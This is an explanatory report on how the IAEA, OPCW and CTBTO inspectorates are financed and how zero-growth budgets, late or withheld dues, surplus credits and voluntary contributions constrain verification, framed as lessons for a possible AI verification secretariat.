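# Zero Growth Budgets, Arrears and Withheld Dues in Arms Control Verification, and What They Mean for an AI Verification Secretariat

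## How treaty inspectorates are paid, and what happens when members do not pay

Many arms control treaties set up a permanent international staff to check whether governments keep their promises. Member governments elect its governing bodies, vote on its budget and fund it, and many also open their own reactors or chemical plants to its inspectors. A government that wants less inspection can refuse entry to inspectors, but it can also act more quietly by voting for a budget that is too small, paying its share late, or not paying. An AI verification secretariat, the permanent staff of a possible international body that would check whether states keep agreed limits on AI development, would face the same problem if the states it monitored funded it.

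Most of the experience comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO). The IAEA, in Vienna, runs checks, known as safeguards, to ensure that governments do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021) counts more than 180 countries with safeguards agreements. The OPCW, in The Hague, verifies what 193 states declare about chemical weapons and the related industry. Its staff of about 500 inspect chemical plants and monitor the destruction of stockpiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's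 *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021). The CTBTO, also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations and a data centre that analyses their signals for traces of a nuclear explosion. It is still a preparatory commission, and cannot carry out on-site inspections, because the 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force. About 80% of its budget goes to verification, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*.

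### The vote and the scale

Member states vote on each year's budget, usually in the autumn before. At the IAEA, the director general drafts the budget, the Board of Governors (35 member states) negotiates it, and the General Conference of all members approves it, typically in September. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority. The OPCW follows much the same process, through an Executive Council of 41 states and a yearly conference of all members. Members must fund this regular budget. Governments can also give voluntary money, called extrabudgetary funds, and often choose what it may pay for.

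The members then divide the bill by a table of percentages, the scale of assessments, and each member's share is called its assessed contribution, or dues. All three bodies adapt the United Nations scale, which reflects each country's capacity to pay and caps the largest share at 22%. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) divides €80,016,754 among its members. Because the OPCW and the United Nations have slightly different memberships, the United Nations percentages of the OPCW's members add up to only 99.213, so most states' shares rise slightly to fill the gap. Germany's, for example, goes from 5.692% to 5.750%, or €4.6 million. The United States stays at the 22% cap and owes €17.6 million, while China owes 20.2%, or €16.2 million, so the two together owe 42% of the total. About thirty of the smallest states owe €800 each.

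In 1971 the IAEA's members adjusted its scale to give developing countries partial relief from the cost of safeguards, and the other members cover the difference. Members have been phasing out this relief since 2006, as Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*.

### Zero real growth and zero nominal growth

Governments also decide, often as a standing policy, how much the total may rise with each budget. Under zero real growth, a budget rises only with inflation, whatever happens to the workload. Under zero nominal growth, the cash amount stays the same. Members have pressed the IAEA towards zero real growth since the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service described the OPCW in 2021 as working under zero nominal growth, and the American assessment for the OPCW was €14.766 million in the accounts and requests for four consecutive fiscal years.

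A budget frozen in cash terms loses a little purchasing power each year, and the losses compound. At 2.5% inflation, it buys about 2.4% less after one year and about 26% less after twelve (1/1.025¹² ≈ 0.74), although members never voted for a cut. An inspectorate that could once employ 200 inspectors could then afford about 149 on the same real pay.

Zero real growth prevents that erosion by keeping the budget's purchasing power constant, but it does not provide for a growing workload. If the number of sites under inspection grows by 3% a year for twenty years, the workload grows by a factor of 1.03²⁰, or about 1.81, and real spending per site falls to 1/1.81, or about 55%, of its starting level. Spending per site is an imperfect guide to the quality of inspection, because cameras, remote sensors and better planning can make staff more productive. Productivity gains of 3% a year would close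 the gap completely, but it is uncertain whether any inspectorate could sustain them for two decades. The decline is much faster when a cash freeze coincides with a growing workload. At the same rates of inflation and growth, real spending per site falls to about 52% of its starting level in only twelve years.

Zero real growth also depends on an accurate inflation forecast. The IAEA's members had approved a rise of 1.7% for 2023 when prices jumped. The agency calculated that it needed 11.6% to keep pace with inflation, and after a special session of the General Conference it got 6.6%. On Mayhew and Kirsten's figures, that left the regular budget about €20 million short of zero real growth, a real cut of about 4%, although the official policy had not changed.

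### From the invoice to the bank account

Once the members have fixed the budget and the scale of assessments, the head of the secretariat writes to each government with the sum it owes. *The Financial Regulations of the Agency* (1994), which the IAEA has since amended, requires payment in full within thirty days of the letter or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. The OPCW's financial regulations (2020) contain the same rule. In practice, most payments are due around the beginning of January.

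Most governments miss that date. On 31 January 2024, 41 of the OPCW's 193 members had paid in full, 15 had paid in part and 137 had paid nothing, and the organization held just under 18% of the year's €74.8 million (OPCW, 2024). The larger sums tend to come later. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) for 15 February lists Germany, Canada and Australia as paid in full, but not France, Italy, Japan or Brazil. Those four had paid by 23 August, and the edition for that date (CTBTO, 2026) lists 95 signatories as paid in full and 27, including China and Russia, as paid in part. The United States is in neither group.

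Unpaid dues may be late, in arrears or withheld. A late payment arrives in full, but after the due date. China, for instance, traditionally pays its United Nations dues in the autumn or at the end of the year, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026). Arrears are dues still unpaid after the year in which they were owed. On 31 December 2021 members owed the IAEA €81.2 million for its regular budget, about a fifth of that year's total. The OPCW's regulations use the word more broadly, for anything unpaid on its due date. Withholding is a deliberate refusal to pay, for a political or legal reason. In June 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that the administration would use its United Nations dues "as leverage" for reform. Early in the year, the account is short by the same amount whatever the reason, but a finance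 officer can plan around a government that always pays in October and cannot plan around one that may never pay.

Salaries and air fares fall due every month, so each organization keeps a working capital fund, a cash reserve that members advance according to the scale and that the secretariat draws on while it waits for dues. In September 2020 the OPCW (2020) warned that, unless overdue money came soon, it would need part or all of this fund in the last quarter to keep operating. Under the OPCW's regulations, the fund should not exceed two-twelfths of the year's budget, or about €13.3 million based on the 2026 dues. The American contribution is €17.6 million and the Chinese one €16.2 million, so even a full fund could not replace either.

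### How the return of unspent money makes the loss permanent

A treaty inspectorate that cannot count on its members' dues has to spend less. The OPCW's regulations require the director-general to keep spending within the funds available for the year, taking into account the income received. An inspectorate often cannot postpone a purchase until the dues arrive, because money left unspent at the end of the budget period is returned to members as a credit against future dues.

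The IAEA and the OPCW handle year-end balances in nearly the same way. When the year closes, accountants take the dues received for that year, add miscellaneous income, and subtract what the organization has spent or is legally committed to spend. They hold the resulting surplus or deficit for twelve months, adding any arrears that come in. After an audit, any remaining surplus goes back to the members in proportion to the scale of assessments.

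A hypothetical inspectorate has a budget of €100 million and a working capital fund of €8 million. Its largest member owes 22% of the budget. The other members pay their €78 million promptly, but by spring nobody knows when, or whether, the largest member will pay. The director can count on only the €78 million and the €8 million reserve, and so cancels €14 million of inspections and leaves posts empty. The consequences depend on when the largest member pays.

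| € million | Largest member pays in January | Pays in December | Pays the following February | Never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues received in year 1 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| Spent on work in year 1 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Late dues received in year 2 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Surplus credited back to members | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Work cancelled and not replaced | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the late dues arrive in December, they are too late to fund a season of inspections. If they arrive in February, the authority to spend them on the first year's work has normally lapsed. Either way, €8 million goes back into the reserve, and the remaining €14 million becomes a surplus that reduces every member's dues in the third year. The budget for that year is still €100 million, with no addition for the work the director cancelled. Over three years the inspectorate has done €286 million of work on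 budgets worth €300 million, although every member has paid all it owed. The late payer gains a little, because its 22% share of the credit is worth about €3.1 million, which would have gone to inspections had it paid on time.

The actual rules allow some flexibility. The 1994 IAEA regulations let the agency carry unfinished activities into the next year if the arrears came in, and the OPCW can carry unspent appropriations from the first year of its two-year programme into the second. A contract signed before 31 December can still draw on the old year's money, which helps with equipment. In both organizations, the governing bodies may also postpone the credit during a cash shortage. These provisions can save a purchase or a research project, but they help less with inspections, because a visit next March cannot establish what a plant was doing last June.

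The United Nations long had a harsher version, which its members changed in June 2026. PassBlue reported that month that the old rule gave members credits even for dues that had never arrived. That rule would treat the €14 million of cancelled work in the last column of the table as unspent money and credit it to members, reducing the next year's dues to €86 million while the budget stayed at €100 million. The member that paid nothing would receive the largest credit. The IAEA and OPCW rules are milder. They count only cash received, and a debtor gets its share of a surplus only after it has paid what it owed for that year.

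### The loss of the vote

The treaties share one penalty for not paying, which is loss of the vote. Article XIX of the IAEA Statute applies it to a member whose arrears reach or exceed the dues it owed "for the preceding two years". The General Conference may still let the member vote if conditions beyond the member's control caused the failure to pay. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same threshold, worded as "two full years", and the same exception. So does Article II of the test-ban treaty, whose English text appears in Uradni list RS's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Pogodbe o celoviti prepovedi jedrskih poskusov (MPCPJP)* (1999), the Slovenian law that ratified it. The formula goes back to Article 19 of the United Nations Charter.

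Because the threshold is an amount, a government can stay just below it indefinitely. A state that stops paying the IAEA at the start of one year owes one year's dues a year later, and by the following January it would owe two and lose its vote. A modest payment in the December before keeps the debt below the threshold. The state can then pay one year's dues every year, like any other member, and never clear its arrears. The regulations apply each payment to the oldest debt first, so the arrears are always recent and always just short of two years' dues. Under the OPCW's broader definition of arrears, the same state would reach the threshold sooner, but the sum it could owe would be the same.

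How much a member can owe without losing its vote depends on its dues. At the OPCW's rates for 2026, one of the smallest states could owe almost €1,600. The United States could owe almost €35.2 million, which is 44% of all members' dues for a year and more than twice the largest reserve the regulations provide for. Both would lose their vote after falling behind by the same number of years' dues, but only the United States' arrears could halt inspections before then.

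A large payer also loses little when it loses its vote. The OPCW's conference decides matters of substance by consensus where possible, and when it votes, the United States has one vote out of 193. Its influence comes from other sources, especially its money. The OPCW and test-ban texts also forbid members to expel a state, and the IAEA and OPCW rules on contributions charge no interest on late dues. For a small state that values its say, or that fell behind because of war or a currency collapse, the rule and its exception may work reasonably well. The IAEA drew up criteria and guidelines for restoring votes, and its General Conference scheduled a review of them for 2000.

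Governments have accepted a stricter rule for the test-ban commission. Under the resolution that founded it in 1996, as published by the CTBTO (2022), a signatory loses its vote if it has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request for payment. The two-year threshold in Article II will replace this rule on the day the test-ban treaty takes effect.

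## The IAEA under zero real growth

The largest payers can limit an inspectorate without missing a payment by agreeing beforehand how much they will vote for. At the IAEA they have done this since the 1980s through the Geneva Group, an informal club of countries that each pay more than 1% of the budgets of United Nations organizations. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, traced the group to 1964 and counted 17 members. Britain and the United States chair it permanently, and the other members include Germany, France, Japan, Canada and Russia. Members coordinate their statements and sometimes lobby the secretariat together, though they do not speak as a bloc at IAEA meetings.

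According to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 article in The Korea Times by former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann, the group of main contributors, most of them Western, began consulting in the 1960s because international organizations were gaining members fast and costing more. In the 1980s, the group started to press for zero real growth throughout the United Nations system, regardless of each organization's work.

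### The votes behind the policy

Findlay dates the policy at the IAEA from 1985, but members were already applying it five years earlier. The IAEA's *Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1980) covers a debate on a draft budget for 1981 with no real growth overall. Safeguards, nuclear safety and technical assistance (help for developing countries' nuclear projects) would grow, and other programmes would shrink. Delegates from Western countries and from the Soviet Union and its allies approved. Canada's delegate noted that safeguards costs would keep rising as new and more complex facilities came under inspection. India's delegate warned that if the total stayed flat while regulation grew, the agency would sacrifice its work promoting nuclear technology.

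By 1985 some contributing states were defending zero real growth as a principle. In the IAEA's *Record of the Forty-First Meeting* (1986), Belgium's delegate wanted it for "absolutely all the international organizations in the United Nations family". The delegate argued that the secretariat had found savings for the 1986 budget so easily that the agency must contain "dead wood" that members had been paying for over many years. Belgium also objected to 44 new posts and refused in advance to accept the preliminary estimates for 1987 and 1988, which implied a rise of about 10%.

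The United States supported zero real growth but worried that money for safeguards had "lagged significantly behind" the growth in nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors were making more than 1,800 inspections a year at about 500 facilities, and more facilities would open from 1987. The American delegate called for enough staff and modern equipment to deal with them, which was hard to combine with the delegate's demand, in the same speech, for substantial cuts to the agency's preliminary budgets for those years.

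The countries that used the agency's other programmes also had votes, and under a flat budget safeguards could grow only if those programmes shrank. Cuba's delegate deplored the zero-growth policy for that reason. In 1985 Iraq's delegate opposed zero growth for promotional work but also opposed any increase in safeguards spending, suggesting that the agency make its inspections more efficient. Iraq was under safeguards, and inspectors uncovered its secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Its position does not prove that it was trying to hide a weapons programme, since countries with no such programme also wanted promotional work to come first.

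Two years later the secretariat proposed real growth of 0.6% for 1988, all of it for nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident. Venezuela could not support even that. The IAEA's *Record of the Fifty-First Meeting* (1987) reports that Venezuela's delegate denied holding any "doctrinaire or philosophical position" in favour of zero real growth and said that the agency ought to grow. But Venezuela also faced increases at other organizations, could not afford them all, and did not want to take on obligations it knew it could not meet. West Germany's delegate defended the cap by arguing that many members had not paid their 1987 dues, and that it made little sense to create permanent posts when the agency might not be able to pay its existing staff.

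France and the Netherlands accepted the 0.6% as an exception. The Dutch delegate, who thought governments should not pay ever larger bills "for activities of marginal importance", conceded that safeguards work had grown for years without significant extra money. China's delegate opposed holding to zero real growth on principle and wanted the budget to be based on needs. Iraq's delegate said Iraq had accepted the policy only as a temporary austerity measure.

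Few countries therefore supported a larger safeguards budget unconditionally. The Geneva Group supplied the principle of zero real growth, but some countries that disliked the principle also voted for it because they could not afford their share of an increase. Others did so because they feared that inspectors would benefit most from one.

*Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support* (Kessler, 1989), written from inside the US State Department, describes the effect on safeguards. Until the mid-1980s the agency could expand safeguards slightly by working more efficiently and dropping low-priority programmes, but those gains then ran out. Safeguards budgets had not grown in real terms for several years, and Kessler expected no growth into the 1990s, although the amount of material and the number of facilities would keep increasing. On this account, the states funding the agency were right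 at first that it had slack, but they kept the cap after the slack was gone.

### The increase of 2003

After 1991 members gave the inspectors more to do but did not raise the budget to match. They strengthened safeguards in response to Iraq, and from 1997 governments began to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to look for undeclared activities. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea, 2006) describes how the safeguards department got through what Shea called the "long lean years". The department gave its inspectors computers and persuaded plant operators to submit their declarations in a form the computers could read. It stationed more inspectors in regional offices, so that they spent more of their time inspecting. It also cut optional inspections, such as those in countries with nuclear weapons, and changed its rules to reduce some requirements.

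The main exception to the policy came in 2003, when members agreed to raise the regular budget by 10% over 2004 to 2007, or about 2.4% a year. Shea credits Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the safeguards department, who took years to convince the Board that safeguards needed a substantial increase. Findlay points to the support of George W. Bush's administration. The United States had long suggested, more strongly under some administrations than others, that spending needed for the agency's legal duties, above all safeguards, should not count as real growth. By that definition, it could back an increase for inspections and still support the cap. Canada, Japan and others wanted rises for inflation only until the agency had dealt with its remaining inefficiencies, and Findlay thinks they had some justification.

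An increase for safeguards also had to keep some balance with technical cooperation, the agency's current name for its assistance to developing countries. According to Shea, the director general refused when governments proposed cutting other programmes to pay for inspections.

### Smaller requests

No later director general has won a comparable increase. The table compares their requests with what the members approved. The figures up to 2016 come from Findlay, except those for 2014, which come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Budget* (2013). The rest come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

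| Budget | Director general's request | What members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22% for 2008–2009 | 2.8%, for prices only |
| 2010 | 11% | 2.7% real growth and 2.7% for prices |
| 2011 | 11% | 3%, including 1% for prices |
| 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1% for prices |
| 2014 | 2.1% real growth | 0.3% real growth and 1.4% for prices |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5%, including 0.1% for prices |
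| 2025 | Zero real growth | 2.2%, for prices only |
| 2026 | Zero real growth | Zero nominal growth |

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, warned in 2007 that the safeguards function was being "eroded over time", but the Board refused even a 4.6% increase for 2008. His request for an 11% increase two years later came during the financial crisis and drew a protest letter from ten members. The first budget update under his successor, Yukiya Amano, repeated the 11% request, and another dispute followed. Findlay partly blames the secretariat, saying it asked for large sums at bad times and gave members little evidence to support them.

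The negotiations over the 2014 budget were the only ones in which the United States took a harder line than the rest of the Geneva Group. Automatic cuts to the American federal budget led the US delegation to refuse even an adjustment for inflation, and other members disagreed about money for technical cooperation. The Board failed to agree in June 2013, but at a special session on 31 July it settled on a regular budget of €349.8 million for 2014 and zero real growth for 2015.

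The gap between request and result shrinks down the table because the directors general asked for less, not because the members became more generous. Shea explains that the safeguards estimates start from the director general's guidance and from a sense, "conveyed informally from the Geneva Group", of what the payers will accept. A request drafted this way reflects what the secretariat expects to get, so it is a poor measure of what inspections cost. In its budget for 2016 and 2017, the agency named every major programme except safeguards as a priority, although Amano's introduction referred to a growing need for verification.

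### The 2025 budget and the work it leaves unfunded

For 2025, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, proposed zero real growth himself. The regular budget was €442.1 million, with €435.8 million for running costs and €6.3 million for capital investment. This was €9.5 million (2.2%) more than in 2024, an increase the agency based mainly on a long-term forecast of euro-area inflation. Grossi decided to cover the much more expensive energy for the agency's buildings and laboratories from the same total. Programmes had to save a total of about €4.8 million a year, or 1.1% of the budget, before they could do any additional work. Verification received €171.4 million, or 39% of the running costs.

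The agency's programme for the year was much larger than this budget. Members approve the programme and the money at the same time, but the programme includes activities that the regular budget does not cover, which the agency labels "unfunded". For 2025 these came to €160.8 million in running costs and €24.3 million in capital spending, or 42% of the regular budget. The agency can carry them out only as far as governments and other donors choose to pay. In 2016 it expected €50 million in voluntary money outside technical cooperation, about 14% of a regular budget of €359.3 million. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 figure is what the agency expected to receive and the 2025 figure is what it would need.

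The unfunded total is also a poor estimate of the inspectors' funding shortfall. The secretariat draws up the list of unfunded work, which covers all the agency's programmes, including agriculture and reactor safety. A finance ministry could reasonably suspect that some entries are wishes rather than needs. But members voted for the programme that contains them, so they cannot easily argue that the work is unnecessary.

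Zero real growth ended, at least for now, with the budget for 2026 and 2027. Grossi had again proposed a 3.8% annual increase for inflation, but members removed it during negotiations, leaving zero nominal growth, as at the OPCW. The regular budget stays at €442.1 million in both years, and the agency puts the loss at €51.0 million. The budget is €16.8 million below the proposal in 2026 and €34.2 million below it in 2027 (442.1 × (1.038² − 1) = 34.2). Verification keeps its €171.4 million in each year. If its costs rise at the same rate, that sum will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025. The agency also lists €187.6 million of unfunded work for 2026.

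Members vote on each year's money separately, so they could still have restored the rise for 2027. An amendment adopted in 1999 would allow two-year budgets, but by July 2023 only 61 of 178 members had accepted it, about half the number needed. The draft for 2027 again contained no adjustment for prices. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), made on behalf of its members and nine other countries, warns that repeated budgets of this kind will in time affect the agency's work, but supports the draft for the sake of consensus. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, also accepted it, but insisted that it set no precedent against adjusting for inflation. By then late dues had become a separate problem. In June the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation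 of the IAEA* (2026).

### Whether verification suffered

The safeguards budget grew by only a few per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2025. In 2014 verification received about €130 million, or 38% of a running budget of €341.6 million. The €171.4 million for 2025 is about 32% more, while euro-area consumer prices rose by a little under 30%.

The workload grew much faster over a longer period. Findlay quotes an estimate from the American nuclear security administration that in about 25 years the number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled, while the stock of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials most useful for weapons, grew sixfold. When Findlay wrote, the inspectorate had stayed at about 250 people for several years. Carlson and Tilemann report 800 inspectors, which probably includes other safeguards staff, and almost 3,000 verification visits a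 year. If the number of facilities has roughly tripled since 1985, when the agency carried out 1,800 inspections at 500 facilities, visits fell from about 3.6 to about two per facility each year. The comparison is rough because the agency may have counted visits or facilities differently in the two periods.

The agency can make fewer visits without weakening its checks, since cameras now do some of the inspectors' work and the number of analysts has increased. Under a system called integrated safeguards, it also deliberately reduces routine inspections in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. The secretariat expected this to save a good deal of money, but its external auditor reported in the accounts for 2011 that it could not demonstrate the savings "in hard figures". An American study from 2010 concluded that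 the extra analysts and training would probably cost more than the agency saved on field work. A companion study projected that the safeguards department's duties would soon exceed its resources and continue to do so until 2030. Both were forecasts, and the department that sponsored them was campaigning for stronger safeguards.

The clearest evidence of damage concerns equipment and buildings. In 2006 Shea reported that the agency needed to replace the laboratory that analyses its nuclear samples and wanted faster results from environmental samples, the swabs that can reveal undeclared work. In 2016 Findlay described a large effort to repair "years of neglect" in the safeguards infrastructure. He also found that the agency had planned to replace 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras in 2016 and 2017, at a cost of €7 million, but had no money for any of them. This is what one would expect from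 a capped budget, because safeguards agreements legally oblige the agency to carry out inspections, which makes it easier to put off replacing a camera than to cancel a visit.

New cases have also strained existing staff. The yearly cost of verification in Iran rose from €3.1 million in 2009 to €12.47 million in 2014, more than in any other country except Japan. About 50 people worked on it, and their office was allowed to take the most capable inspectors and analysts from the rest of the department. Findlay expected at least short-term bottlenecks elsewhere, because the agency recruits slowly.

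None of this shows that inspectors missed a diversion because of the budget. The agency's best-known failure, Iraq's secret programme, did fall in the years Kessler described. But inspectors then mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and a larger budget would probably have bought more visits to the same sites. Shea, who wanted the agency to have more money, judged in 2006 that its capabilities were "vastly superior" to those it had when Iraq first broke the rules, and most of that improvement came under zero real growth.

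The payers can also defend the cap by pointing to the agency's reputation for value. According to a report from an American government laboratory, PNNL (2012), the White House budget office gave the IAEA a value-for-money score of 100%, and a United Nations panel called it an "extraordinary bargain". Advocates of a larger budget quote these ratings to argue that the agency deserves more, but the same ratings could support the view that the cap works. Findlay, a critic of the policy, accepts that it forced the agency to stay compact, set priorities and look for efficiencies. The share of the budget going to management fell steadily over the decade before he wrote.

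The agency reports that it is still finding savings. It identified €10.7 million a year for 2022 and 2023, mainly in staff and travel, about €6.8 million for the next two years and €4.4 million for 2026 and 2027. It also cut a net 47 full-time posts from 2022 to 2025. If all the savings recur every year, they come to about €22 million, or 5% of the regular budget after six years. That is a respectable result for a public body, but it amounts to less than 1% a year. Members have now removed €34.2 million from the 2027 budget, about one and a half times the total savings the agency has reported since 2022.

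Audits do not settle how much slack remains. The external auditor approved the agency's accounts for 2025, and the European Union, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, praised the agency for using 99.8% of its regular budget. But an agency could keep sound accounts and spend nearly all its budget while inspecting too little or too much. The internal audits are more relevant. Internal auditors rated seven of their eight reports for 2025 "some improvement needed", and the secretariat drew up a plan to strengthen how it manages verification work.

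The IAEA cannot easily use future growth in its workload to argue for a larger budget. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, notes that 31 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear power capacity by 2050. But much of the current construction is in countries with nuclear weapons, where the agency has fewer duties. The world also had 407 reactors in mid-2023, 31 fewer than at the peak in 2002. The extra work will come mainly from countries building their first plants and from new types of small reactor that need new inspection methods. Nobody knows how many of either there will be, and the IAEA's secretariat cannot say what safeguards will cost in the coming decades.

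## IAEA work that depends on voluntary contributions

Carlson and Tilemann recall in The Korea Times that some governments insisted on a smaller regular budget for the IAEA whatever its work cost, but paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The agency has been able to accept voluntary contributions since 1957, but it has relied on them much more in recent years. Based on figures from Mayhew and Kirsten, the regular budget made up about two thirds of the money the agency planned to use in 2018, 61% in 2023 and 57% in 2024–2025.

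These plans assume that donors will pay for everything on the agency's list of unfunded work. Actual income in 2024 was lower than planned, but the share from dues was close to the plan. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) reports income of €724.1 million, 58% of it from dues.

### How the money arrives

The IAEA's rules on voluntary contributions are strictest for safeguards. Mayhew and Kirsten explain that the agency must pay for inspections from the regular budget but may use voluntary contributions for research, equipment and training. Most of these contributions come through national support programmes, which began with an American one in 1977 and numbered 23 by 2023. The safeguards department keeps two lists of what it needs, and a government chooses something from them. The government may then have its own laboratories do the work, lend an expert, donate equipment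 or send money, usually earmarked for that task.

Donors pay for many things that inspectors cannot work without. In its 2026 plan, the IAEA has €22.2 million in its regular budget to supply inspectors with instruments and needs another €7.5 million from donors. It also needs €3.4 million for analysing samples and €1.4 million for training its own safeguards staff. Nearly half the cost of inspections in countries with nuclear weapons, which accept them by choice, is unfunded (€1.4 million of €2.9 million), as is most of the work of the small team that coordinates the support programmes. Still, voluntary contributions paid for only €26.5 million (12%) of the €214.1 million that the agency spent on verification in 2024.

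The Technical Cooperation Fund works more like dues. Members agree a target for the year, and the Board assigns each a share based on the scale of assessments, but nobody has to pay. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* calls Canada's C$3.93 million payment a "voluntary assessed contribution". Since 1997 the agency has put some pressure on members to pay by considering their payment records when it allocates projects and buys equipment. The IAEA received 95% of the target for 2024.

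If the fund falls well short, the agency can cut the programme. As of 2023, it had last done so in 2011. Projects that members have approved but the fund cannot cover wait for a donor. In 2024 donors gave €35.8 million for technical cooperation on top of the fund. Some of this came through the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which the agency set up in 2010 and to which the United States pledged $50 million over five years. In February 2026 the G77 group of developing countries noted the target of €98 million for 2027 and called for "sufficient, assured and predictable resources" (G77, 2026).

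Nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear and radioactive material from theft and sabotage, has the least secure funding. When the agency expanded this work in March 2002, it considered four ways to pay for it, two of them compulsory, and chose a voluntary fund with no target. Some members expected that assessed contributions would eventually be needed, but members have never reached a consensus on them. The regular budget has covered a small part since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2026 that part is €7.3 million, and the agency hopes donors will provide the other €43.0 million, or 85%.

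Finally, the director general can appeal for money when a new task arrives between budgets. The agency has raised money this way for Ukraine, where its staff are stationed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and for Iran. These contributions can fall quickly. Those for Ukraine were €23.2 million lower in 2024 than in 2023, which accounted for most of an 11% drop in the agency's voluntary cash income.

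### Who gives

The accounts for 2024 list every donor. The table shows the largest payers of dues and some of the largest donors, in millions of euros. "Extrabudgetary" covers gifts to the agency's own programmes and extra gifts for technical cooperation, but not payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund.

| Donor | Dues | Technical Cooperation Fund | Extrabudgetary | Extrabudgetary money per euro of dues |
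|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105.8 | 23.7 | 62.8 | €0.59 |
| Japan | 32.7 | 7.4 | 27.4 | €0.84 |
| Australia | 8.6 | 1.9 | 9.6 | €1.11 |
| United Kingdom | 17.8 | 4.0 | 9.1 | €0.51 |
| France | 17.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | €0.34 |
| Germany | 24.9 | 5.6 | 3.5 | €0.14 |
| Russia | 7.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | €0.42 |
| China | 62.1 | 14.1 | 2.3 | €0.04 |
| All donors | 423.3 | 92.2 | 156.2 | €0.37 |

The United States gave 40% of the IAEA's extrabudgetary money and Japan gave 18%. Four countries gave 70% of it, so the agency depends on fewer governments for this money than for its dues.

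China is a significant voluntary donor only to the Technical Cooperation Fund, although Carlson and Tilemann call it a significant player in voluntary funding. It is the fund's second-largest contributor, which makes it the third-largest voluntary donor overall, with €16.4 million. Contributions to the fund go into a common pool, whereas donors usually choose the purpose of extrabudgetary gifts, and China gave less in such gifts than the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia. Matching Japan's extrabudgetary gifts would be cheap for China, at about €25 million more a year, or 40% of its present dues. Western governments that are comfortable with earmarked money might become less so if China earmarked it on that scale.

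### Monitoring the Iran nuclear deal

The IAEA depended on voluntary contributions to monitor the interim nuclear agreement that Iran and six powers reached in November 2013, which gave inspectors wider access. *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal*, an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, put the extra cost at $12 million a year, of which the United States paid about $1.8 million. The IAEA estimated that it would need €5.5 million for the period up to the end of June 2015. It could find about €0.5 million by rescheduling work and moving staff, and it had €0.4 million left from earlier contributions. It had to ask members for the remaining €4.6 million.

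The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the agency was to check that it kept to them. The checks included access to uranium mines and mills and constant surveillance of the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to UN News' *UN atomic energy watchdog will need more than $10 million a year* (2015). Amano, then the director general, asked for €9.2 million a year, with about €3 million to apply the Additional Protocol in Iran and €6.2 million to monitor the deal's own limits, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement*.

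Amano made this request on 25 August 2015. Nasralla, in *IAEA says needs more money to implement Iran nuclear deal*, reported that voluntary contributions had so far covered the cost of monitoring, €800,000 a month, but would run out at the end of September. The Washington Times (2015) added that the agency would need at least another €160,000 a month until the deal took effect, and that the United States had promised to make sure it had enough. The Board authorised monitoring for as long as Iran's commitments lasted, but "subject to the availability of funds".

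By June 2016 the IAEA had more than twice as many people working on verification in Iran as before the interim agreement, and 2.3 times the budget, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016). Ilgar reported for the Azerbaijani news agency Trend that safeguards spending from voluntary contributions rose by 10.9% in 2016 to €29.8 million. The IAEA attributed the rise mainly to its work in Iran and to a project to modernise its safeguards computer systems.

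The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but the monitoring continued. In 2025 the agency put the annual cost of the monitoring at €10.4 million. Donors paid €4.6 million of this, and members had by then moved the other €5.8 million, more than half, into the regular budget. The American share is harder to trace because the agency's list of donors gives only a total for each country, with no breakdown by purpose. Congress appropriated the same $94.8 million in voluntary contributions to the agency in every fiscal year from 2017 to 2020, which rules out a general cut in response to the deal's collapse. But that sum covered everything from cancer treatment to safeguards. Canada, another donor, made a grant for monitoring Iran in its 2024–2025 financial year.

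Donors still pledged money less than a year ahead. In February 2025, the IAEA had enough pledges to last until the end of the year (IAEA, 2025). In May, it gave the same date, by then seven months away (IAEA, 2025). At the end of August, pledges covered the next five months, to the end of January 2026 (IAEA, 2025). That was still longer than the five weeks of funding the agency had in 2015, when Amano made his appeal.

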